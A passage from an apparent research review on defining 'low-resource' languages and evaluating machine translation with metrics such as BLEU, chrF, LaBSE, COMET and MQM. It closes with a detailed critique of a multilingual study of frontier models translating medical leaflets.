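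The estimates for the word-count tiers assume 500 words a page, which gives about 8 billion words of Korean, 100 million of Tagalog and 30 million of Maltese in the March 2026 crawl. FineWeb2 combines many crawls but drops duplicates and poor text, so its totals could be several times larger or smaller. Even so, Tagalog would need 20 times as many words as estimated here to leave the low tier, and Maltese almost 70 times.

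Korean ranks in the middle by corpus share and at or near the top by most other measures. It has a lot of plain text and many annotated datasets.

The schemes disagree most about Tagalog. Under Joshi's classes it is one of the 53 best-resourced languages of almost 2,500, in the same class as Indonesian and Hebrew. In Burkert's tiers it is in the bottom third. This is partly because Joshi and colleagues ranked Tagalog against thousands of languages with almost no data, while Burkert and colleagues ranked it against 29 others that all have a settled written standard. The schemes also use different measures. About 80 million people speak Tagalog, but much of the Philippine web is in English, which reduces Tagalog's share of Common Crawl without affecting the number of Tagalog pages on Wikipedia. Ethnologue also lists Tagalog separately from Filipino, the national language based on it, and gives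 them different levels of digital support, so the resource level can depend on which name a researcher looks up.

Maltese has only about half a million speakers, but because of European Union funding it would probably rank higher by parallel data than by web text. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge this support but still classify Maltese by its small amount of web text, whereas for Korean they give investment more weight than web text. This looks inconsistent, but it makes some sense if the aim is to estimate how much a model has learned, since extra training in Korean improves the model directly, unlike a Maltese spellchecker.

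Anyaegbuna and colleagues chose Tagalog as a low-resource language for their leaflet study based on corpus share. That choice is consistent with Burkert's tiers, but under Joshi's classes Tagalog would not be typical of the languages with the least data.

### Is "low-resource" a useful label?

Researchers have called 1,073 languages low-resource, and these range from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion. Massoud and Ahmadi found the label, or a similar one, in 4,789 of the 80,314 papers in the main archive of language-technology research. Researchers have applied it to both Basque, which has few speakers but strong institutions and a high ABAQUS score, and Wixárika, an Indigenous language of Mexico. Massoud and Ahmadi conclude that the term has become vague because almost any language lacks data for some task.

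Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers about such languages to find out what their writers meant. They identified four aspects:

- **Socio-political conditions**, such as poverty or a language's exclusion from schools, government and the media.
- **Human and digital resources**, including speakers, linguists, researchers and people's access to computers and phones.
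- **Artefacts**, which include written descriptions of the language, datasets and software.
- **Agency**, or how much say a community has in what others build for its language.

The most common criterion was a lack of data, but the papers meant different kinds of data, such as annotated text, plain text or benchmarks. Some papers in the wider search used "low-resource" to describe things other than languages. They applied it to subject areas with little annotated data, or to experiments in which researchers discarded data from a well-documented language to simulate scarcity.

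Languages in the same data class can need different kinds of help. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are both in Joshi's class 1. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, yet it has better digital support than Kalaallisut, which has about 50,000 speakers and is the language of instruction in Greenland's schools. Nigatu and colleagues argue that Cherokee most needs new speakers, and that collecting more text from the few who remain might not help it much. For Kalaallisut, more digital data is a sensible goal. Nigatu and colleagues want researchers to name the shortage they mean, with terms such as "low-web-resource" for a language with little text online or "expert-constrained" for one that few linguists study.

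The reasons for keeping a rough label are mostly practical. Researchers cannot write a profile of every language in a study of 1,600. Nigatu and colleagues accept that separate terms are hard to use in work on many languages, but ask researchers in such cases to at least define "low-resource" clearly. Alastruey and colleagues call the definition somewhat arbitrary but use levels anyway, because grouping languages lets researchers see patterns in results from hundreds of them.

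Zamir and colleagues use their tiers to choose a method. For low-resource languages, they clean the available text, add machine-translated text and continue training an existing model on the mixture. Their models for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori did about 12% better on average than strong multilingual models across 12 benchmarks. They consider this approach infeasible for extremely low-resource languages, so they translate the user's question into English, have a language model answer it, and translate the answer back. With Inuktitut, this was about 14% more accurate than asking the model directly.

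A rough label is good enough for a decision like that, because developers can test the result and switch methods if they have misjudged a language near a boundary, but it is less suitable for general claims about quality. For example, a study that finds good translations into Tagalog can accurately report good results for a low-resource language, as defined by corpus share. A reader who associates "low-resource" with the 2,191 languages in Joshi's class 0 would expect far too much of a model translating into Warlpiri.

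## Measuring preserved meaning and matching wording

A translation's measured quality also depends on how evaluators score it. Some measures assess *meaning preservation*, or how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps, whatever words it uses. Others assess *lexical fidelity*, or how closely its words or strings of characters match those of a comparison text, usually a reference translation. A program can measure lexical fidelity by counting matches, but measuring meaning preservation requires either people who read both languages or a model that substitutes for them, and both are scarce for low-resource languages.

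### BLEU and chrF

The best-known measure of lexical fidelity is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n words in a row. "Take this medicine" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. For each length from one to four words, the program calculates a *precision*, the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it, so a system cannot score well by producing "the the the the". BLEU then combines the four precisions:

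BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the precisions. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero if any of the four is zero.

BP is the *brevity penalty*. Without it, a system could translate only the easy words, leave out the rest and still have high precision. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, then BP = 1 when c ≥ r and BP = e^(1 − r/c) when c < r.

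Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, adding up the matches in all sentences before working out the precisions. A single sentence often has no four-word match, so many programs apply *smoothing*, which replaces a count of zero with a small positive number.

chrF works in a similar way on runs of one to six characters. It combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of the reference's character runs that also occur in the translation:

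chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

Because "medication" and "medicine" share the letters "medic", chrF gives some credit for using one in place of the other, whereas BLEU gives none. Researchers usually set chrF's β parameter to 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and word pairs.

### Two medical instructions

Two short instructions show how far apart wording and meaning can be. The counts below ignore capital letters.

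| | Correct paraphrase | Dangerous omission |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Take medication twice daily | Do not take this medicine with food |
| Translation | Take medicine two times each day | take this medicine with food |
| Matching 1-grams | 1 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Matching 2-grams | 0 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Matching 3-grams | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Matching 4-grams | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | e^(1 − 7/5) = e^(−0.4) = 0.67 |
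| BLEU | 0 | 67 |

"Take medicine two times each day" would serve a patient well, but the only word it shares with the reference is "take". One common smoothing method would raise its score to about 8. "Take this medicine with food" reverses the instruction, yet every n-gram in it occurs in the reference, so it loses points only for being two words shorter than the reference.

A high BLEU score does not guarantee that a translation preserves the meaning, although people who work with these scores often assume it does, even while accepting that a low score can hide a good translation. Suppose the reference is "Take 10 mg of this medicine each morning with water". A translation that changes "10" to "100", a tenfold overdose, scores 78, while one that keeps the dose but writes "milligrams" for "mg" scores 71. The second scores lower because "mg" is further from the start of the sentence and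 so belongs to more n-grams.

Measures based on wording can also miss changes in meaning that come from word order. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) points out that these measures typically score "The mat sat on a cat" higher than "My cat sat on a rug" when each is compared with "The cat sat on a mat".

### Scoring meaning with LaBSE, BERTScore and COMET

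LaBSE is a neural network that turns a sentence in any of more than 100 languages into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Its developers trained it on pairs of translations, adjusting it until a sentence and its translation received similar vectors and unrelated sentences received different ones. To score a translation, an evaluator runs both texts through the network and calculates the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a and b:

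similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LaBSE needs no reference translation, because it can compare an English source directly with its Greek translation or with a back-translation into English.

BERTScore represents each token as a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It matches every token in the translation to the most similar token in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Matching every reference token to the translation in the same way gives the recall, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of the two. Because BERTScore compares tokens by similarity, "two times" can earn credit for resembling "twice".

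*SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how COMET predicts the score that a human rater would give a translation. A multilingual *encoder*, usually XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on text in 100 languages, turns the source, the translation and the reference into three vectors. COMET joins the vectors and feeds them into a smaller network, which outputs the predicted score. During training, developers adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its score and a human rating of the same translation.

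Most of the ratings come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that COMET scores have consistently agreed with human ratings better than BLEU scores have. COMETKiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, and Google's MetricX is trained on ratings in much the same way as COMET.

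COMET scores reflect wording as well as meaning. COMET is trained to predict human ratings, and raters also mark down clumsy or unnatural writing. It also compares each translation with a reference, which is only one particular human wording. A lower score can therefore mean lost meaning, awkward phrasing or a different style from the professional translator's.

### Counting errors with MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores a translation by its errors. An annotator reads the source and the translation, marks each faulty span, assigns it a category such as omission or grammar, and grades its severity. Each severity grade has a fixed point deduction. Skorobogat and colleagues deduct 1 point for a minor error such as slight awkwardness, 5 for a major error that alters the meaning, and 25 for a critical error such as an invented statement or a safety risk. A passage passes if at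 least 80 of 100 points remain.

Under this scheme, "take this medicine with food" scores 75 and fails, while "Take medicine two times each day" keeps all or nearly all of its points, so MQM ranks the two instructions correctly. The pass mark is lenient in another respect, since a passage with four major errors scores exactly 80 and passes.

MQM results depend on how carefully the annotators read. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, cite median times of 49 seconds per passage for MQM and 34 seconds for a simplified version called Error Span Annotation (ESA). They had professional translators re-examine English–Russian translations from the 2024 WMT competition without time pressure. The translators took a median of 6.3 minutes and found 4.7 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 in the competition's own ratings. A group that followed the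 ESA rules but had to meet stricter language requirements found 3.3, so most of the difference came from the annotators and the time they spent, not the rules. Annotators who spend half a minute on a passage miss many errors, and a metric trained on their ratings can learn to miss the same kinds of errors.

Language models can now do much of this marking. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, measured how well different annotators found the errors that expert linguists had marked, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Another expert scored 45.5, the competition's annotators scored 20.6, and a combination of three language models scored 52.1 at about a twentieth of an expert's cost. That test covered English to Russian, and the study's five other language pairs also involved only well-resourced languages.

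### Lost negations and wrong numbers

An automatic metric is most useful to a hospital if its score drops sharply for errors that could hurt someone. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, tested this for English and Greek. Two translation experts took professional Greek translations of 1,212 English sentences and wrote 1,850 faulty versions, each with one deliberate error. LaBSE and COMETKiwi then scored the correct and the faulty Greek against the English. The table shows how often the correct version received the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance, and how much lower LaBSE scored the faulty version on average.

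| Error | LaBSE: correct version higher | LaBSE: average drop | COMETKiwi: correct version higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 93% | 0.023 | 99% |
| Number | 98% | 0.048 | 89% |
| Date or time | 99% | 0.033 | 72% |
| Omission | 93% | 0.038 | 99% |
| Unit or currency | 84% | 0.018 | 90% |
| Who did what to whom | 69% | 0.012 | 99% |
| Tense | 71% | 0.006 | 83% |
| Pronoun | 40% | 0.0001 | 89% |
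| All errors | 88% | 0.028 | 94% |

LaBSE nearly always ranked the negated sentence lower, but in practice an evaluator has one translation and no correct version to compare it with. If the correct translation scores 0.95, the reversed one will score about 0.93, which is still above 0.90, the level that Anyaegbuna and colleagues treat as high preservation of meaning. Averaging makes the difference even smaller. In a leaflet of 20 sentences, scored one at a time, a single reversed instruction would lower the mean by about 0.001.

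Scoring the whole leaflet at once would miss an error on page two, because the version of LaBSE that Kalogeros and colleagues ran reads only the first 256 tokens.

The weakness on negation comes partly from how researchers define similarity. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), they usually define it mainly by topic. "Take this medicine with food" and "Do not take this medicine with food" have the same topic, so a system built on that definition will place them close together.

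COMETKiwi did better on negation but worse on numbers and dates, which are what a vaccination schedule contains. A simple program that compares the digits in the source and the translation would catch many of those errors. Greek is also a well-resourced language, so the metrics may do worse on Haitian Creole.

Current models may not lose negations often. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) tested this with a language model as judge, because its researchers did not trust the usual metrics to detect lost negations. The judge labelled the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated. The labels mostly matched the source, though slightly less often for negated sentences.

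### Why scores in two languages are hard to compare

Researchers who compare two systems on one language can ignore many of a metric's quirks, because the same quirks affect both systems. Comparing scores for Tagalog and Spanish is much harder, because the quirks may differ between the two languages.

BLEU depends on how text is split into words, and Chinese has no spaces between words. For example, the reference 每天服药两次 and the translation 每日服药两次 both mean "take medicine twice a day". If the program splits text only at spaces, each sentence is a single word, the two words differ, and BLEU is zero. If it treats every character as a word, five of the six match and BLEU is 54.

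Anyaegbuna and colleagues found that BLEU scores against professional translations ranged from 15.5 for Chinese to 54.3 for the highest-scoring language. They attribute the low Chinese score to how Chinese characters correspond to English words, but BLEU compared two Chinese texts, so the way the program split the Chinese is a likelier explanation. Either way, the low score is not evidence that the Chinese leaflets were worse.

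BLEU also penalizes valid differences in word form. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) gives the example of Hausa *littafi* (book), whose plural is *littattafai*. A translation that uses a different but valid plural gets no credit for that word. The penalty is larger in languages that pack a phrase into one long word, because one unexpected ending makes the whole word a mismatch. A sentence of three long words also has no 4-grams for BLEU to match. chrF reduces the problem because most of the letters still match.

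Learned metrics are reliable only in languages that their encoder represents well. Adjovi and colleagues tested four language models on translation into Hausa and Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers. XLM-RoBERTa covers 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a BLEU of 0.53 in Fongbe, and the researchers thought its output too poor to show to human raters. Yet its COMET score in Fongbe was the highest of the four, at 0.432 against 0.356 to 0.375 for the others, while its COMET score in Hausa was the lowest.

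BERTScore hardly distinguished good translations from bad ones in either Fongbe or Hausa. Its encoder gave different sentences within a language almost identical vectors, with similarities above 0.99. BERTScore also missed the difference in quality between the two languages. Native speakers rated the systems' Hausa translations between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 and their Fongbe translations between 1.0 and 2.2, but Claude Sonnet 4's translations scored 0.878 in Hausa and 0.884 in Fongbe.

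The references can also be poor. Adjovi and colleagues checked 50 of their references and found an average quality of 2.94 out of 5. One that should have been in Fongbe was in Chinese. Their human ratings covered only three systems and 50 sentences per language, so the finding about BERTScore is better supported than their ranking of the models.

In a larger study, Li and colleagues collected over 63,000 ratings from native speakers of 13 African languages, who judged how well translations of news sentences preserved the meaning. They calculated the rank correlation between each metric's scores and these ratings. They also developed SSA-COMET, a version of COMET that uses an encoder covering more African languages and is trained on the new ratings.

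| Translation into | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Hausa | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Kikuyu | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Average of ten languages | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

On average, the standard COMET did worse than BLEU, which it usually beats easily in European languages. COMET's two best results were for Amharic and Hausa, the only two of the ten languages that XLM-RoBERTa covers. SSA-COMET did poorly on Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that its own encoder does not cover.

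Human raters also disagree with each other. Li and colleagues left Zulu out of the test because the rank correlation between its two raters was only 0.11. The correlation for Hausa was 0.48, so a metric that reaches 0.50 in Hausa agrees with a rater about as well as another rater does.

Alastruey and colleagues found that MetricX's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.60 for translation between high-resource languages to 0.44 between low-resource ones. The correlation for chrF++ fell only from 0.42 to 0.39, but was still lower than MetricX's in both groups. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) notes that COMET was trained mostly on ratings of translations involving European languages, and recommends looking for translations that score high on COMET and low on chrF. These are often fluent but differ in meaning from the source.

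Other tests are more encouraging. *VakyArth* (2026) compared COMET with native speakers' ratings in four Indian languages and found a rank correlation of 0.86, though each language had only one rater. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), COMET and MetricX agreed with human judgments much better than BLEU did, even though neither had been trained on ratings of Esperanto. XLM-RoBERTa does cover Esperanto, however. As in the African results, it seems to matter more that the encoder has learned the language than that the metric was trained on ratings in it.

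*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that COMET agreed more closely with native speakers' ratings for Bengali (a correlation of 0.34) than for Chinese (0.12), even though Bengali is the lower-resource language. LaBSE was the weakest metric in all three languages tested, with correlations of 0.18 for Bengali, 0.15 for Thai and −0.02 for Chinese. One possible reason for COMET's lower correlation in Chinese is that the Chinese translations were all about equally good, which leaves little to rank. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) mentions similar concerns about learned metrics when translations are very good.

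These correlations measure how well a metric ranks translations within one language, not whether a score of 0.85 means the same thing in two languages. This matters for the leaflet study, where COMET scores for the two low-resource languages are not equally trustworthy because XLM-RoBERTa covers Tagalog but not Haitian Creole.

### Round-trip translation

Round-trip translation avoids the problem by never scoring text in the target language. A model translates an English sentence into a language such as Khmer. Then, in a separate request that does not include the original, it translates the Khmer back into English. A judge compares the two English sentences. The method needs no reference translations, the judge needs to know only English, and researchers can use the same source sentences for every language.

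Burkert and colleagues use three small language models as judges to rate how well each returned sentence preserves the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. A paraphrase can get full marks, so "raining heavily" scores 5 as a return of "raining cats and dogs", although its BLEU score would be very low. To check the judges, three professional linguists rated 300 of the same sentence pairs. The linguists' average rating correlated with the judges' average at 0.78 overall, 0.80 for the best-resourced tier of languages and 0.78 for the least-resourced. The judges therefore work about equally well whichever language the sentence passed through.

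However, the linguists did not see the intermediate translation, and the oldest objection to the method is that the back-translation can misrepresent that translation's quality. Harold Somers argued in 2005 that a bad translation can come back as good English and a good one can come back garbled. In the extreme case, the system copies its input. If a system that should translate "Do not take this medicine with food" into Haitian Creole returns the English sentence unchanged, the "back-translation" is identical to the original, but a patient who reads only Haitian Creole cannot understand the instruction.

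Milder versions of this problem are more likely today. A model may leave an English medical term untranslated, or use the same wrong word in both directions. It may also produce a clumsy literal translation that another model can translate back but a patient cannot understand. Alastruey and colleagues found that raters marked down translations in Modern Standard Arabic when the target was Egyptian Arabic, and a sentence in the wrong variety can still be translated back into English with its meaning intact.

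Researchers have offered several replies to the objection that round-trip tests can miss bad intermediate translations. Burkert and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Aiken and Park, in which round-trip quality correlated with human ratings of the one-way translation. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that copying was characteristic of early statistical systems. They also wrote 60 sentences designed to make the method fail, with idioms, ambiguous words and misleading syntax, and sent them through their eight chains of four languages. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on their main benchmark. When the researchers read the intermediate translations, they saw that stronger models often carried awkward phrasing back into English instead of repairing it, because the instructions asked for a faithful translation. But both rankings come from round-trip tests, so they could agree even if both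 tests missed bad intermediate translations.

Evidence from outside the method is stronger but narrow. Skorobogat and colleagues compared round-trip scores with ratings on LMArena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, and found a rank correlation of 0.94. They compared only six model configurations, so this correlation means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent configurations. The seven languages were Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, all well-resourced. LMArena users also judge answers to requests of every kind, not only translations.

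Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested whether a model understands its own translation mistakes better than other models do. They had a different model translate each leaflet back, and the average LaBSE score changed by less than 0.001 across 1,550 comparisons. This makes it unlikely that models scored well by decoding their own mistakes. The test does not rule out that untranslated English terms, which any model can read, raised the scores, and LaBSE scores change only slightly when an instruction is reversed.

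Bad translations that a round-trip test misses raise the scores of the languages models write worst, so they make the gap between high- and low-resource languages look smaller than it is. They therefore cannot explain a steep decline in round-trip scores. Good translations garbled in the back-translation could exaggerate a decline, but Alastruey and colleagues found that general models usually read a low-resource language better than they write it, so most of the loss probably happens in translating into that language. When a round-trip test finds no gap, missed errors remain a possible explanation until someone who reads the language checks the translations.

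## The eight-language medical study that found no gap in meaning

The main evidence that frontier models translate equally well at every resource level is the leaflet study that Anyaegbuna and colleagues published in March 2026. They concluded that the models preserve medical meaning about as well in Tagalog and Haitian Creole as in Spanish. However, the high-resource languages did better in one of their comparisons, which used professional translations. How convincing the conclusion is depends on which scores one trusts and on how much the lack of a significant difference can prove.

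### Four models, 22 documents and eight languages

The four models were GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each translated the same 22 English documents for patients. Eleven were Vaccine Information Statements, which are leaflets from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about vaccines such as those against polio, shingles and influenza. The other eleven came from the American Cancer Society and covered what happens after a diagnosis, the side effects of treatment, and skin cancer. Anyaegbuna and colleagues chose documents that already had professional translations in all eight languages.

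Each model then translated its own output back into English, in a separate request that did not contain the original. It also translated the professional translation back into English, as a benchmark. Across 22 documents and eight languages, the four models completed 702 of 704 translations.

The researchers ran five checks. They scored the back-translations against the English originals, compared the translations with the professional ones, repeated the back-translation with a different model, compared the four models' translations with each other, and counted the English medical terms left in the text.

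### Back-translation scores

The back-translation check relied mainly on LaBSE. Anyaegbuna and colleagues treat a score above 0.90 as high preservation of meaning and a difference of 0.05 as meaningful. All four models averaged above 0.92. High-resource languages averaged 0.948 and low-resource languages 0.952, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.066). If the two groups were really the same, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6.6% of the time.

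The low-resource languages scored slightly better than the high-resource ones, so the p-value close to the cut-off does not mean that they were almost significantly worse. Averaging the per-language scores in the study's supplement gives 0.9525 for the two low-resource languages and 0.9485 for the four high-resource ones.

| Language | Resource level | Share of Common Crawl | LaBSE after back-translation | BLEU against professional translation |
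|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Medium | 0.67% | 0.976 | 41.6 |
| Haitian Creole | Low | 0.003% | 0.955 | 37.2 |
| Spanish | High | 4.41% | 0.954 | 54.3 |
| Vietnamese | High | 1.08% | 0.953 | 50.1 |
| Tagalog | Low | 0.008% | 0.950 | 43.8 |
| Russian | High | 6.48% | 0.945 | 33.4 |
| Chinese | High | 6.18% | 0.942 | 15.5 |
| Korean | Medium | 0.80% | 0.937 | 21.7 |

The best and worst averages both belong to medium-resource languages, Arabic and Korean, which differ by 0.039, about ten times the gap between the high and low groups. The rank correlation between corpus share and LaBSE is −0.48, so languages with less text tended to score higher. With only eight languages, that could easily be chance, but the scores show no sign of falling as text becomes scarcer.

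### Agreement with professional translations

COMET, which scores each translation against the professional version, averaged 0.879 for high-resource languages and 0.837 for low-resource ones (p < 0.001). That gap is about ten times the LaBSE gap, where low-resource languages scored higher.

The COMET gap does not appear in the BLEU scores. The low-resource languages averaged 40.5 and the high-resource languages 38.3, because Chinese had the lowest BLEU of any language. Much of that low Chinese score is probably due to how the program splits Chinese text into words, so BLEU is little help in deciding whether the COMET gap is real.

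Anyaegbuna and colleagues stress that a translation can keep the meaning while using different words from the professional's. That would explain a low BLEU score more easily than a low COMET score, since COMET's developers trained it to tolerate different wording. The gap could still come partly from the metric, since COMET's encoder was not trained on Haitian Creole. The translations may also have been somewhat worse, perhaps clumsier, in ways that disappeared when a fluent model translated them back into English.

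### Agreement between models

Using a different model for the back-translation changed the average LaBSE score by only 0.0009, so the high scores probably did not come from models decoding their own mistakes. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested nine pairings of translator and back-translator. Kimi K2 served only as a translator in these pairings because of processing constraints and its content filters.

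They also compared the models' translations with each other, without translating them back into English. The average LaBSE similarity over 1,047 pairs was 0.946. Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 agreed most closely (0.963), and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed least (0.925). Agreement was higher on the cancer documents (0.982) than on the vaccine leaflets (0.909), which Anyaegbuna and colleagues attribute to the simpler, more declarative language of the cancer material.

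The researchers argue that a model with a systematic bias would have diverged from the other three. Close agreement rules out errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all four share. The four companies probably trained on much of the same public web text, and the overlap may be even larger for languages with little text. If the only Haitian Creole sources for a term use it oddly, all four models may learn that usage and agree on it.

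### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

A non-significant result can mean that two groups barely differ, or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal a real difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe how an *equivalence test* can separate the two cases. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, then runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to check whether the data rule out a true difference larger than the margin. If both succeed, any difference is too small to matter. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

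Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formulas for two groups. With d as the observed difference, Δ as the margin, σ as the standard deviation and n₁ and n₂ as the group sizes:

t(upper) = (d − Δ) ÷ SE

t(lower) = (d + Δ) ÷ SE

SE = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not run an equivalence test on their main result, but their published figures allow a rough one. The difference is 0.952 − 0.948 = 0.004, and the margin is 0.05, their threshold for a meaningful difference. The comparison covers about 176 low-resource and 352 high-resource translations. A p-value of 0.066 corresponds to a difference about 1.84 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.0022. This is approximate because the researchers compared ranks, not averages.

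The upper test then gives (0.004 − 0.05) ÷ 0.0022 = −21, and the lower test gives (0.004 + 0.05) ÷ 0.0022 = 25. The upper test needs a value below −1.65 and the lower test needs one above 1.65, so the groups are equivalent by a wide margin. The result would hold even with a much larger SE, because scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.95 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.22, and even that would give test values of −2.3 and 2.7.

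This calculation treats every translation as independent evidence, although the low-resource group consists of only two languages and the same 22 documents. Counting each language as one data point is better for drawing conclusions about low-resource languages in general. Comparing the four high-resource averages with the two low-resource ones gives a 90% interval from −0.006 to 0.014 for the difference. The table shows the result for three margins.

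| Margin | Counting translations (interval 0.000 to 0.008) | Counting languages (interval −0.006 to 0.014) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| 0.01 | Equivalent | Undecided |
| 0.005 | Undecided | Undecided |

The results are undecided mainly because the low-resource languages may be better by more than the margin. They might also be worse by more than the margin, but only when counting languages at a margin of 0.005, and then only slightly. A hospital would worry about worse scores, and the data rule out the low-resource average being worse by more than about 0.006. Testing only whether scores are worse by more than a margin is called *non-inferiority* testing, and it works for human ratings as well as automatic scores. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* found AI translations largely comparable with professional ones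 in Spanish but inferior in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

The test that Anyaegbuna and colleagues left out supports their conclusion, since the two low-resource languages scored as well on LaBSE as the four high-resource ones. It is harder to say what a LaBSE score of 0.95 guarantees.

### A margin wider than a reversed instruction

Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to justify an equivalence margin by its practical consequences, but Anyaegbuna and colleagues give no clinical reason for their margin of 0.05. In the Greek test by Kalogeros and colleagues, a wrong number lowered the LaBSE score by an average of 0.048 and a reversed negation by 0.023, both less than that margin. If these errors lower LaBSE scores by similar amounts in other languages, a model could make one in every sentence of its Haitian Creole leaflets and still count as equivalent to a model that made none.

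To exclude one reversed instruction per 20-sentence leaflet, the margin would have to be about 0.001. Lakens gives an approximation for the number of translations needed in each group:

n = 2 × (z(α) + z(β/2))² ÷ (Δ ÷ σ)²

With a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the numerator of the sample-size formula is 17.1. The p-value implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.024, so the study would have needed nearly 10,000 translations in each group, but it had about 176 in the low-resource group. Bilingual readers counting errors directly would find them far more efficiently.

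LaBSE's insensitivity comes from its training. *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, describes how it learned to pick out a sentence's translation from a batch of sentences. The other sentences in the batch are usually about something else, so a model can tell "Do not take this medicine with food" from a sentence about football even if it ignores "not". After a larger version of LaBSE scored 83.8 on a matching test, against 83.7 for the original, the developers suspected that the task was too easy and suggested training with harder wrong answers.

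This matters less if current models rarely lose negations. The six open models in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* rarely did, and the four models in the leaflet study are far more capable. But the main tests in the negation paper used English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, so they are weak evidence that models preserve negation in Haitian Creole. They also did not cover doses or warnings. Lammert (2026) reports in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* that even in Spanish, clinicians reviewing discharge instructions found mistakes in negation and urgency that automatic scores had often missed.

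### Did LaBSE read the whole leaflet?

The usual public release of the model, Sentence Transformers' *LaBSE*, processes only the first 256 tokens of a text, as in the Greek test. That is roughly 200 English words, while a CDC vaccine statement fills two pages. The leaflet study's methods section does not mention splitting documents before scoring them. If the researchers gave this release whole documents, the scores reflect only the opening of each leaflet.

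One of the study's controls is compatible with that. Anyaegbuna and colleagues shuffled the sentences of some English documents, without translating them, and compared the result with the originals. LaBSE gave a score of 0.81, which they take as confirmation that the metric is sensitive to structure. But a shuffled document contains the same sentences as the original, so a metric that processed the full text might be expected to give a higher score. A metric that processed only the first 256 tokens would be comparing largely different sentences on the same topic, and a score around 0.8 would be unsurprising. The control does not prove that this happened, since LaBSE may react strongly to word order over a long text.

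The control shows that the size of a drop in LaBSE score has little to do with how dangerous the change is. Reordering the sentences lowered the score by 0.19, about eight times as much as reversing a negation did in the Greek sentences.

### Professional translations scored lower than the models'

Anyaegbuna and colleagues also back-translated the professional translations, to confirm that the method gives good translations high scores. The averages ranged from 0.928 with Gemini 3 Pro as the back-translator to 0.942 with Claude Opus 4.5, while the models' translations averaged about 0.95. Taken at face value, these scores put the models ahead of the professionals by about 0.015, a larger difference than the one between high- and low-resource languages.

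The machine translations may have been better, but there are other explanations. A professional translator writing for patients may reorder a sentence, split it, or replace an idiom, and each change makes the back-translation less like the original. A model that follows the English phrase by phrase produces a closer back-translation, so the score may partly reward literal translation. *The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation* (2025), a study of Chinese, found that models often sacrifice deeper meaning for literal consistency. Some professional translations may also follow an older edition of a leaflet, so their back-translations would differ from the current English regardless of quality.

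The validation is also incomplete because it shows that good translations score well but includes no deliberately bad translations to test whether those score badly. Literal translation is a particular concern in low-resource languages, where a model may have learned the words but not the natural way to combine them.

### English terms in the Tagalog leaflets

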